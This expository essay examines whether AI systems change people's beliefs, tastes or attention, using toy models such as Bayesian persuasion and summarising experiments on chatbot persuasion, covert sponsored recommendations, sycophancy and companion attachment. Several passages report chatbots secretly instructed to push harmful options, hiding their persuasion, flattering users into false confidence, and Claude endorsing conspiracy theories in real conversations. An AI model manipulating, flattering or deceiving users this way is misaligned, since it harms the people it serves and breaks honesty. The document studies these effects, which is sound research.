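Carroll and colleagues regard flattery and clickbait as consistent with their model, but say it is still an open question whether deployed recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies. Answering it requires evidence about the users themselves, which experiments and field studies have begun to provide.

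### Limiting how much a system can change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so the aim should be to govern that influence. They criticize ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, and they expect it would often recommend doing nothing in practice. Their alternative allows some influence but limits its size and speed.

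To measure the influence, they compare a person's expected tastes under the system's policy, π, with her expected tastes under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]).

Here E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance, so Δ(t) is the gap at time t. The gap must never exceed δ, and the gaps summed over the whole period must not exceed a budget, B.

Suppose a viewer's taste for long films is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and would stay there under the baseline. A recommender that shows mostly short clips lowers it by one point a week, so the gap from the baseline is 1 in the first week, 2 in the second and so on. If the maximum gap δ is 8 and the total budget B is 30, the system exceeds the budget in week 8, when the gaps add up to 36, and the maximum in week 9.

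The example also shows two weaknesses in the formula. δ limits the size of the gap at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A system could move the viewer from 42 to 58 in a single week without exceeding δ. A speed limit would have to compare her tastes with those of the week before. The formula also uses expected tastes, so a system that was equally likely to push her to 90 or to 10 would have a gap of zero. Both problems look fixable, for instance by measuring the gap separately for each path her tastes might take.

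More fundamentally, the size of a change doesn't indicate whether it is good. Rosa's new love of Spanish might use up more of the budget than a mild gambling habit. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other requirements, including that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate and that people must not regret the result too much, judged by their final tastes. The requirement about regret has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have produced the tastes people use to judge the result. Limiting the influence reduces this danger, but only if somebody can set sensible limits. The proposal leaves δ, B and the measure of distance open, and nobody has yet tested it in an experiment.

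### What would have happened without the system

Several of these remedies depend on knowing how a person's tastes would have developed without the system's influence. Natural-shifts reward scores outcomes by those tastes, constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from them, and ParetoUD compares every plan with inaction. The penalties in the simulations and the limits in *Constructive Alignment* also need a baseline.

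For many systems it is unclear what inaction would mean. A feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may affect what people like. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranked stories by votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Random recommendations are easy to define, but no one's tastes would naturally develop in response to them.

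The choice of baseline can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that after a year with a music service, a listener's taste for jazz is 60 out of 100. It would have been 50 with no service, 58 with random recommendations and 70 with a rival service. Her taste for jazz is therefore 10 points higher than it would have been with no service, 2 points higher than with random recommendations and 10 points lower than with the rival. If the maximum allowed gap is 5 points, the service passes only when the baseline is random recommendations.

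Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should vary with the setting. An AI tutor, for instance, might have to stay close to what a human tutor would do. This is reasonable, but someone must decide beforehand which influences are acceptable, and the system's designers may benefit from a particular answer.

They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's tastes are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. A strict limit on departures from that baseline would have stopped the assistant from steering Sam from gambling to chess.

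## Telling a change of belief from a change of taste

Comparing a system with a baseline can show that the system changed what someone does, but not whether it changed their beliefs or their tastes. Bob might keep clicking on conspiracy theories because he now believes them, or because he enjoys them as stories without believing them. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when researchers cannot observe preferences, they can compare the actions people take in a fixed situation under the system's policy and under the baseline. That measure cannot distinguish the two cases. But Bob is mistaken only if he believes the theories, and in that case telling him the truth might help him.

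### Four ways to sell a flask

Suppose Maya is looking at a steel flask that costs $20. We can write its value to her as

V = Σ aₖwₖbₖ,

adding up over its features. Here bₖ is how much of feature k she believes the flask has, wₖ is what each unit of it is worth to her, and aₖ is the attention she pays to it, where 1 is the attention she would pay on careful reflection. The b's are her beliefs and the w's are her tastes.

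Maya correctly believes that the flask keeps tea hot for 4 hours, and each hour is worth $2 to her. It also has 4 birds engraved on it, which are worth $1 each. The flask is therefore worth $12 to her, and she would normally leave it in the shop. A chatbot could make her willing to pay $30 in any of these ways:

| What the chatbot does | What changes | Her gain by earlier tastes | Her gain by later tastes |
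|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that tea stays hot for 13 hours | Belief | −$8 | −$8 |
| Gives her a liking for birds, so that each is worth $5.50 | Taste | −$8 | +$10 |
| Keeps her mind on the birds until she has paid | Attention | −$8 | −$8 |
| Reminds her that the flask doesn't leak, which is worth $18 to her but had slipped her mind | Attention | +$10 | +$10 |

The sales record is the same in all four cases. The gains in the table are based on the true facts about the flask and the attention Maya would give on reflection.

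The false claim didn't change Maya's tastes, so we don't have to choose between two sets of them. An hour of hot tea was always worth $2 to her, so the flask was worth $12 and she lost $8 by her own standard. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which are roughly those they would have if they knew the relevant facts. An economist who uses informed preferences can call Maya's purchase a mistake without claiming to know what is worth wanting better than she does.

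If the chatbot gave Maya a liking for birds, looking at her informed preferences doesn't help. In this case she knows everything about the flask, so we again have to choose between her earlier and later tastes.

### Two families of models

In *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) divide theories of persuasion in a similar way. In belief-based models, a message changes behavior by changing what people think is true, whether or not they reason well. In preference-based models, it changes behavior in some other way. The second group covers more than changes in taste, since it includes the models of Stigler and Becker and of Becker and Murphy, in which tastes never change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow admit that calling the whole group preference-based stretches the term.

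Preference-based models predict that a message can persuade people even if it contains no information. In one experiment in the survey, a South African lender varied the letters it sent to offer past clients loans. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The photograph contained no information about the loan, but it probably didn't give clients a lasting taste for debt. It may have led them to read the letter, or to believe that the lender was prosperous. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that content that seems uninformative can affect beliefs through such signals or by directing attention.

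Attention can have large effects even when tastes hardly matter. In November 1997, *Nature* and an inside page of *The New York Times* reported that a drug from EntreMed might cure a type of cancer, and EntreMed's shares rose 28 percent. The following May, the *Times* ran an almost identical article on its front page. The shares rose 330 percent in a day and stayed above their old level for the next year. The second article contained no new hard information, and investors' desire for money presumably hadn't changed. Many of them may have missed the first article, in which case attention raised the price by changing their beliefs.

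### A listener who does not lose on average

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a pure case of belief shaping. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order, but he must report the result honestly. He cannot pay the judge or change how much she values a just verdict.

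Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would always be right and would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
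|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows how the investigation works. When the evidence points to guilt, she calculates that the chance of guilt is 30 out of 60, or one half. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty. Of every 100 defendants, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right 70 percent of the time.

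The prosecutor can't do better than this. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of those she convicts must be guilty. With 30 guilty defendants, she convicts at most 60.

The judge does not lose, because she could always ignore the evidence. Let a₀ be what she would do without it, and a*(s) her best action after seeing evidence s. For every s,

E[u(a*(s)) | s] ≥ E[u(a₀) | s],

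where u is her utility. Averaging over all the evidence she might see, she does at least as well as if she had never listened. The argument doesn't depend on how she weighs the two errors. If a wrongful conviction were twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would need the chance of guilt to be two-thirds, and the prosecutor could get only 45 convictions, 15 of them wrongful. Those 15 errors would count as 30, the same as acquitting all 30 guilty defendants. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can gain from persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

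This protects the judge only on average, and it does nothing for the 30 innocent people she convicts.

### What a chatbot's user may not know

The same numbers can be applied to a shop. Suppose a $20 flask is worth $30 to 30 out of 100 shoppers and $10 to the other 70, but no shopper knows which group she is in. The flask is worth $16 on average, so nobody buys it. A chatbot learns each shopper's group by asking questions, then recommends the flask to all 30 shoppers it suits and to 30 of the others. Shoppers who know this rule value a recommended flask at $20 on average, so they are just willing to buy. The seller sells 60 flasks, and half the buyers gain $10 while the other half lose $10. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a similar result for companies that design free trials. They find that the trial that is best for the company leaves buyers no better off on average.

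Now suppose the shoppers believe the chatbot recommends flasks only to people who would benefit from one. The chatbot can then recommend a flask to everybody, and 70 of the 100 shoppers lose $10 each while 30 gain $10 each, a combined loss of $400. Their tastes haven't changed, and their only mistake is their belief about the chatbot.

So the listener's protection depends on her knowing the sender's rule for choosing what to mention. In the standard model, which Kamenica (2019) sets out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, she sees this rule before the evidence. A chatbot's users do not see its rule, and even the company that trained it may not be able to state one.

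The listener can be safe even without the assumption that the sender always reports honestly. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report sometimes follows the announced rule and sometimes contains whatever the sender likes, and the listener can't tell which. If she knows how often the sender chooses the content, she can discount the report accordingly and still not lose on average. Honesty mainly helps the sender, because it gives the listener more reason to act on his reports.

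Listeners can know a sender's incentives and still discount the message too little. In an experiment by Cain and colleagues that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, people earned money for accurately guessing how many coins were in a distant jar, with advice from others who could see it up close. When the advisers earned more for high guesses than for accurate ones, the guesses were 28 percent higher, although everyone knew how the advisers were paid. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego 2022) tested several theories of communication in the laboratory, including this one, and found that people responded in the predicted directions, but that not everyone behaved as the theory predicted in detail.

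A sender can exploit such errors. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a sender who starts without knowing how a listener misjudges evidence and learns it while persuading her. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day has many chances to learn this. A sender may not need new evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), persuaders supply an interpretation of facts that people already have, and are more effective when they can tailor it to each person in private.

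Even people who reason perfectly may become confident in something false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and users who update their beliefs correctly, given what they assume about the chatbot. Each user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she gives an opinion and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With some probability, it picks or invents the evidence that best supports her opinion.

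When the chatbot always flattered users who thought it impartial, half of them at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, since it could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that it might be flattering them became sure of the false claim much less often, but when it flattered them in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, they did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot.

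This is compatible with the result about the judge, which compares listening with not listening. An informed user may gain on average from a somewhat flattering chatbot, but gain less than she would from an impartial one and sometimes end up badly wrong.

Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. Their model assumes that persuasion doesn't change people's tastes, so a change of taste is another possible reason.

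### Tests that separate the channels

Researchers can use at least five tests to investigate how a chatbot persuaded someone. None is conclusive, but they fail in different ways.

| Test | Result if beliefs changed | Result if tastes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Pay people to state the facts accurately | Their answers differ from those of people who never used the chatbot | Their answers are the same |
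| Let people try the product without its label | They enjoy it no more than others do | They enjoy it more |
| Check again later | The effect ends when they learn the truth | The effect outlasts the truth |
| Ask what they would pay to undo the change | Something, once they know the facts | Possibly nothing |

The most direct test is to correct the claim. Suppose the chatbot both lied to Maya about the tea and gave her some liking for birds, and she would now pay $30. If she would pay $17 after learning the truth, the lie accounts for $13 of the $18 increase. This assumes that she believes the correction and that it has no other effect. But corrections can overshoot. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that after a chatbot had raised belief in a conspiracy theory, a debriefing lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving it lower than before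 the conversation. Such an overshoot could hide a change of taste.

When a chatbot changes both a person's belief about a feature and her taste for it, there is also more than one way to calculate how much of the change in value comes from belief. Suppose a chatbot raises the hours of hot tea that Maya expects from 4 to 6, and what each hour is worth to her from $2 to $5. The value of the heat rises from $8 to $30. Correcting her belief would lower it to $20, so belief seems to account for $10 of the increase. But if the chatbot had changed only her belief, the value would have risen from $8 to $12, an increase of $4. Neither answer is wrong, and they differ because each change magnifies the effect of the other.

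Paying for accurate answers, as in the experiment with the coins, gives people a reason to report what they think. If Maya's answers are as accurate as everyone else's but she will still pay more, the false claim about the tea doesn't explain why. However, she may have another false belief that the researcher did not ask about, for example that her friends will admire the flask. The test also can't detect a change of attention, since she may know a fact but not think of it in the shop.

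A trial without labels works best for food and drink. If people who saw a campaign for a cola enjoy it no more than others do when neither group knows what it is drinking, the campaign has not changed their taste for its flavor. But people may care about what a label represents, such as who made the product or how the maker treats its workers, and a trial without labels hides this. A label can also improve the experience, so a mistaken belief can produce real enjoyment.

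A related test outside the laboratory compares households that have bought a product with households that haven't. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of television advertisements for a new yogurt. For households that had never bought it, one more advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. For households that had bought it, the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that the advertisements worked by informing people, since those who had eaten the yogurt had less to learn. It does not rule out a change of taste among the newcomers, whose tastes may have been easier to change.

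A lasting change may still be a change of belief, because people can keep a belief for years if nothing contradicts it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that a conversation with a chatbot still affected belief in different conspiracy theories one to two months later in some analyses, but not in others. The chatbot's task was to change beliefs, so an effect can last that long without involving tastes. Tastes can also be brief, like a craving for chips.

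People may not pay to undo a change in their tastes because, like Dana, they no longer want the old ones back. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking people, before they receive a message, what they would pay to avoid it. If the message only provides information, a rational person has no reason to pay to avoid it except to save time, because she can ignore it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a charity that hung notices on doors a day before its collectors visited. The notices reduced the share of people at home by 10 to 25 percent, and donations fell by 30 percent when the notices included a "do not disturb" box to tick.

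These households seem to have been avoiding more than information. But they may have wanted to avoid the discomfort of refusing someone at the door, and that discomfort is not a change of taste. Someone who knows she is easily misled also has reason to avoid a persuasive message, even if it would change only her beliefs.

Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them would be simpler, but their answers don't show whether their beliefs or their tastes changed. People can give the same evidence more weight because they trust its source more, without any change in what they value. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), one kind of personalization made an AI system more influential without any new evidence. Participants reported feeling more influenced, but noticing this did not appear to help them resist.

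### Where the split blurs

Suppose a chatbot tells Nora how farmers keep hens in cages, and she stops buying the eggs. If she didn't know this before, her beliefs changed, and a researcher can check whether the new ones are true. But suppose she already knew, and the chatbot convinces her by argument that a hen's suffering matters. If there are moral facts, she has acquired a belief that may be true and that a fully informed Nora might share. If there are none, her tastes have changed. An experimenter can't pay her for accuracy without first settling whether moral facts exist. A researcher can still check the argument for false premises and bad logic, which may be enough to judge some cases.

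A false claim about someone's identity can become true because he acts on it. Suppose a chatbot tells a cautious man that he is adventurous at heart and should book a climbing trip. He goes, and after a year of climbing he is adventurous. If we correct the claim before the trip, he may stay at home, but a year later it no longer needs correcting. His taste for climbing began with a false belief but no longer depends on one, so his informed preferences now support the trip.

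Learning to appreciate something can involve all three channels. Suppose an AI tutor teaches a listener to follow the separate melodies in a fugue. She learns facts about how composers write fugues, notices things she used to miss, and comes to love the music. Stigler and Becker could say that her taste for musical enjoyment stayed constant and she became better at producing it. Whether she would have wanted the lessons beforehand, had she been informed, depends on what counts as information. If it includes knowing how a fugue sounds to a trained ear, she needed the training to get it, and the training may be what changed her tastes. If it doesn't, she could have known every fact about fugues and still not wanted to hear one.

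## What experiments show about conversational AI's influence on beliefs and wants

Most experiments on chatbots record what people choose, or how strongly they agree with a statement, before and after a conversation. A change in either could come from beliefs, tastes or attention. Few researchers try to separate these explanations, but the details of an experiment often make one of them more likely.

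### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software made a random fifth of the books it found "sponsored," so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

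| How the software promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

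Readers who noticed no promotion count as zero in the last column. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. Sales of sponsored books rose sharply only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

The share was 61.2 percent without the labels and warning and 55.5 percent with them. With about 400 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, and the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. This is discouraging for the idea that clear labels would let people refuse the advertising while keeping the advice.

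The chatbots rarely invented facts. More often they added warnings about the other books or described them briefly and flatly, and readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. The experiment didn't control how much they did this, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that the chatbots influenced choices mainly by shifting readers' attention and their beliefs about the other books. Nobody had read the books yet, so the experiment can't show whether anyone came to enjoy a different kind of book.

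After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded readers really wanted their books. But the average book in the catalog cost $7.40, and most people in every group preferred the dollar. The test shows only whether a book is worth more than $1 to a reader, so it would not detect the loss to someone who took a book worth $2 to her when she could have had one worth $6.

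The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. This resembles testing the effect of correcting a false claim, except that the researchers corrected beliefs about the chatbot's motives and did not change its descriptions of the books.

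In this experiment, chatbots raised the share of participants choosing an arbitrary set of books to about 40 percentage points above chance. Hayek doubted that any one seller had this much power over buyers, but the experiment removed the safeguards he relied on. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and no rival chatbot was available. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it doesn't show whether people learn to distrust such a chatbot.

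### Advertisements that look like advice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that profiled users and worked suitable products into its answers. In the experiment, 179 people completed a few tasks, such as planning a trip, and chatted freely for a few minutes. Participants used either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads.

Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those whose advertisements were labeled "Sponsored" did not notice the label. People who used GPT-4o with unlabeled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements, partly because some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Each group had only about 30 people, so that comparison is tentative. When the researchers brought up advertising,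 many participants called it manipulative.

These participants had a false belief about the chatbot, much like the shoppers who thought it recommended flasks only to people who would benefit. The advertisements could also direct people's attention. One participant had never considered using a travel website until the chatbot linked to one. But Tang and colleagues measured what participants thought of the chatbot and the products, not what they bought, and did not follow up with them.

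### Choices with a right answer

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants read about an imaginary user's problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. They rated four options before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. One option suited the user, and the other three were harmful. One of the harmful trackers resembled an online scam, and another had hidden subscription costs. Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with secret instructions to promote a harmful option.

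In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with the manipulative version and 13 percent with a neutral one, so the odds of switching were about five times as high (42/58 compared with 13/87). The latest version of the paper gives odds ratios between 5.24 and 7.96 for its comparisons. Giving the model a list of psychological tactics made little difference, so a company would not need much expertise to produce these effects.

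Because the scenario specified the user's needs and budget, a participant who came to favor the scam had probably formed a mistaken belief about it. The emotional scenarios are harder to interpret. Someone who comes to prefer venting her anger to talking a problem through may have changed her mind about what works, or about how she wants to treat people. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The choices were hypothetical, and they did not test whether the changes lasted.

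### Political facts, true and false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted agreement by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

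The researchers gave the models different strategies. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the argument to fit the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to data about the individual added less than a point.

This pattern suggests that the models mostly changed beliefs, although the experiments can't exclude a change in what people valued.

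Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

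### AI against expert persuaders

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who are good at persuasion. Across the project, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations. The political conversations concerned ten British policies and lasted about 14 minutes.

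| Persuader | Effect on agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

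In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, which suggests that it worked by changing beliefs. But participants also rated it above the fundraisers for arousing emotion and encouraging commitment, so the experiment doesn't isolate how Claude raised donations.

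Most of these effects later faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1, and neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

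Because the change in preferences fades, judging outcomes by people's later preferences may give different verdicts depending on when we ask. Suppose someone would normally give 40 pence but gives 60 after talking to Claude. She may approve of the larger gift that evening but by the autumn think 40 was right. Her preferences would then match those she had before the conversation, but she would already have given the extra 20 pence. A company that sells something during the conversation needs the change to last only until the customer pays.

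### Writing assistants and flattery

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favored one side, and its slant affected both what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterward. The survey was part of the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The software also dates from the GPT-3 era, so the effect's current strength is unknown.

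A newer paper, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests that attention is part of the explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that an opinionated assistant suggested. Suppose a writer would normally think of three benefits of social media and three equally important harms. If the assistant keeps suggesting benefits, she may conclude that social media is good for society without changing her mind about any of the six points. The paper describes its evidence as not strictly causal.

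Flattery can change how people judge their own conduct. In the live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a flattering AI about a conflict became about one point more convinced on the rating scale that they were right. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship and half a point more likely to say they would use the AI again.

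The first two results may have a single cause, since someone who thinks she did nothing wrong sees less reason to apologize, even if she values the friendship as much as before. As with Nora and the hens, whether her judgment that she did nothing wrong counts as a belief depends partly on whether there are moral facts. The wish to return is closer to a new want, but people also rated the flattering answers as better, so they may have wanted to come back because they mistook flattery for good advice.

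### Conversations outside an experiment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude. A conversation had the potential to distort value judgments if the user handed moral decisions over to the AI. For example, Claude might call a user's partner "toxic" and recommend a breakup without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.

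Among the severe kinds, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so severe potential for distorted value judgments was even rarer. Handing a judgment to an AI also doesn't necessarily change anyone's values, since a user may ask Claude to judge her partner because she expects it to apply the values she already has.

The actual harm that Sharma and colleagues describe mostly concerns beliefs and actions. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me." Their regret suggests that their values had stayed the same and that the messages did not express them. An economist who inferred these users' preferences from the messages would have been wrong even if their tastes had not changed.

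The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how the same people would have behaved without Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion did receive a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, which offers some support for the worry about training on users' approval.

### Wanting a companion more and enjoying it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a taste. The researchers assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a version of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers they added to the model's internal activity to make it friendlier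 or subtracted to make it more distant.

At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. Yet their sadness at ending the conversations grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. The friendly versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

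Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and here the two diverged. A preference ranking doesn't distinguish them. If Dana will pay more for her chatbot each month while enjoying it less, her choices reveal a growing preference for it. The change is an improvement by her later tastes only if those tastes are defined as what she wants. If tastes are defined as what she enjoys, she might be worse off by both her earlier and her later ones.

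The experiment does not show this about anyone. The friendly versions were still slightly more engaging at the end, so people had not come to want something they disliked. Sadness at parting increased with the distant versions too, and the rise came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so people may have been sad to lose a routine.

Users of the friendly versions were also more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, and four weeks of use changed their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. If someone hates to say goodbye because she thinks the chatbot will miss her, correcting that belief might end her attachment. The study by Kirk and colleagues is therefore better evidence that AI can create a want than that it can create a taste that doesn't depend on any belief.

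### Why the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

An AI system can influence only people who pay attention to it, and most of these experiments paid participants to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does. If an AI changes people's views by 13 points, but only one voter in 200 will discuss politics with it for 15 minutes, its average effect across all voters is 0.065 points. A leaflet that changes people's views by 0.2 points and reaches half of voters would have a larger average effect, 0.1 points.

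People also have existing opinions, friends who disagree with the chatbot and other sources of information. In an election, both sides can use AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out. Developers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Strangers in a typed conversation may also be easier for an AI to outperform than a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

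These doubts seem strongest for politics, which many people would rather not discuss with a chatbot, but people shopping for a coat or looking for company may start the conversation themselves. In the survey before the companion experiment, a third of participants reported using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year without being paid to do so.

Experiments can also understate an effect. Salvi and colleagues promoted randomly chosen books, while a real seller could pick books each reader was likely to accept. That would probably increase sales, but it might also harm readers less, since the books would suit them better. Repeated conversations could strengthen an influence or make people wary of it. The companion experiment gives some reason to expect both, since people's enjoyment faded as their attachment grew.

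### The missing measurements of taste

Of these ten studies, only the companion experiment follows something like a taste over several weeks, and it can't separate that taste from people's beliefs about the AI. The others measure choices, opinions, intentions or the content of conversations. Together, the studies give good evidence that chatbots can change what people believe and notice, but much less evidence that chatbots change what people value for its own sake.

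A version of the book experiment could test this more directly. Suppose a chatbot persuades some readers to choose a fantasy novel. Researchers could correct anything misleading it had said and give the same novel to a similar group who had never used the chatbot. Months later, they could compare how much each group had enjoyed it and offer both groups a new choice of books without any promotion. If the persuaded readers enjoyed the novel more and chose more fantasy, the chatbot had probably changed their tastes. If the groups differed only in their first choice, the chatbot had probably influenced that purchase without changing their tastes.

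## Measuring whether recommender systems change tastes

Researchers could follow up the book experiment by giving both groups the same novel. Recommender systems are harder to study because they select much of what people see, and engineers keep retraining them on how people respond. When someone's viewing changes, the cause may be a change in the person, the system or both.

### Why clicks do not reveal tastes

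Suppose a video app shows a user 30 crime videos in every 100, and he clicks on 6 of them. Some months later it shows him 60 in every 100, and he clicks on 12.

| | Crime videos shown per 100 | Clicks on them | Clicks per crime video shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Later | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The viewer's clicks on crime videos have doubled, but so has the number of crime videos he could click on. These data are therefore no evidence of a change in taste.

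His clicks don't prove that his taste stayed the same, either. If the app started with the 30 crime videos most likely to appeal to him, the next 30 probably appeal to him less, so his click rate could stay steady even as his taste for crime videos grows. The rate can also rise without any change in his taste. If the app learns that he prefers heists to murders, he might click on 30 percent of the crime videos it shows him. And if he always taps the first video when he gets on the train, his clicks partly reflect the order of the feed.

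What people watch on large platforms depends heavily on what the system shows them. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), 80 percent of nearly 97 billion viewing hours on Netflix came from recommendations. Researchers have long tried to account for this. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) estimated whether a user had come across an item separately from whether she liked it. A Radiohead fan who has never played a similar band's music may dislike the band or never have heard of it.

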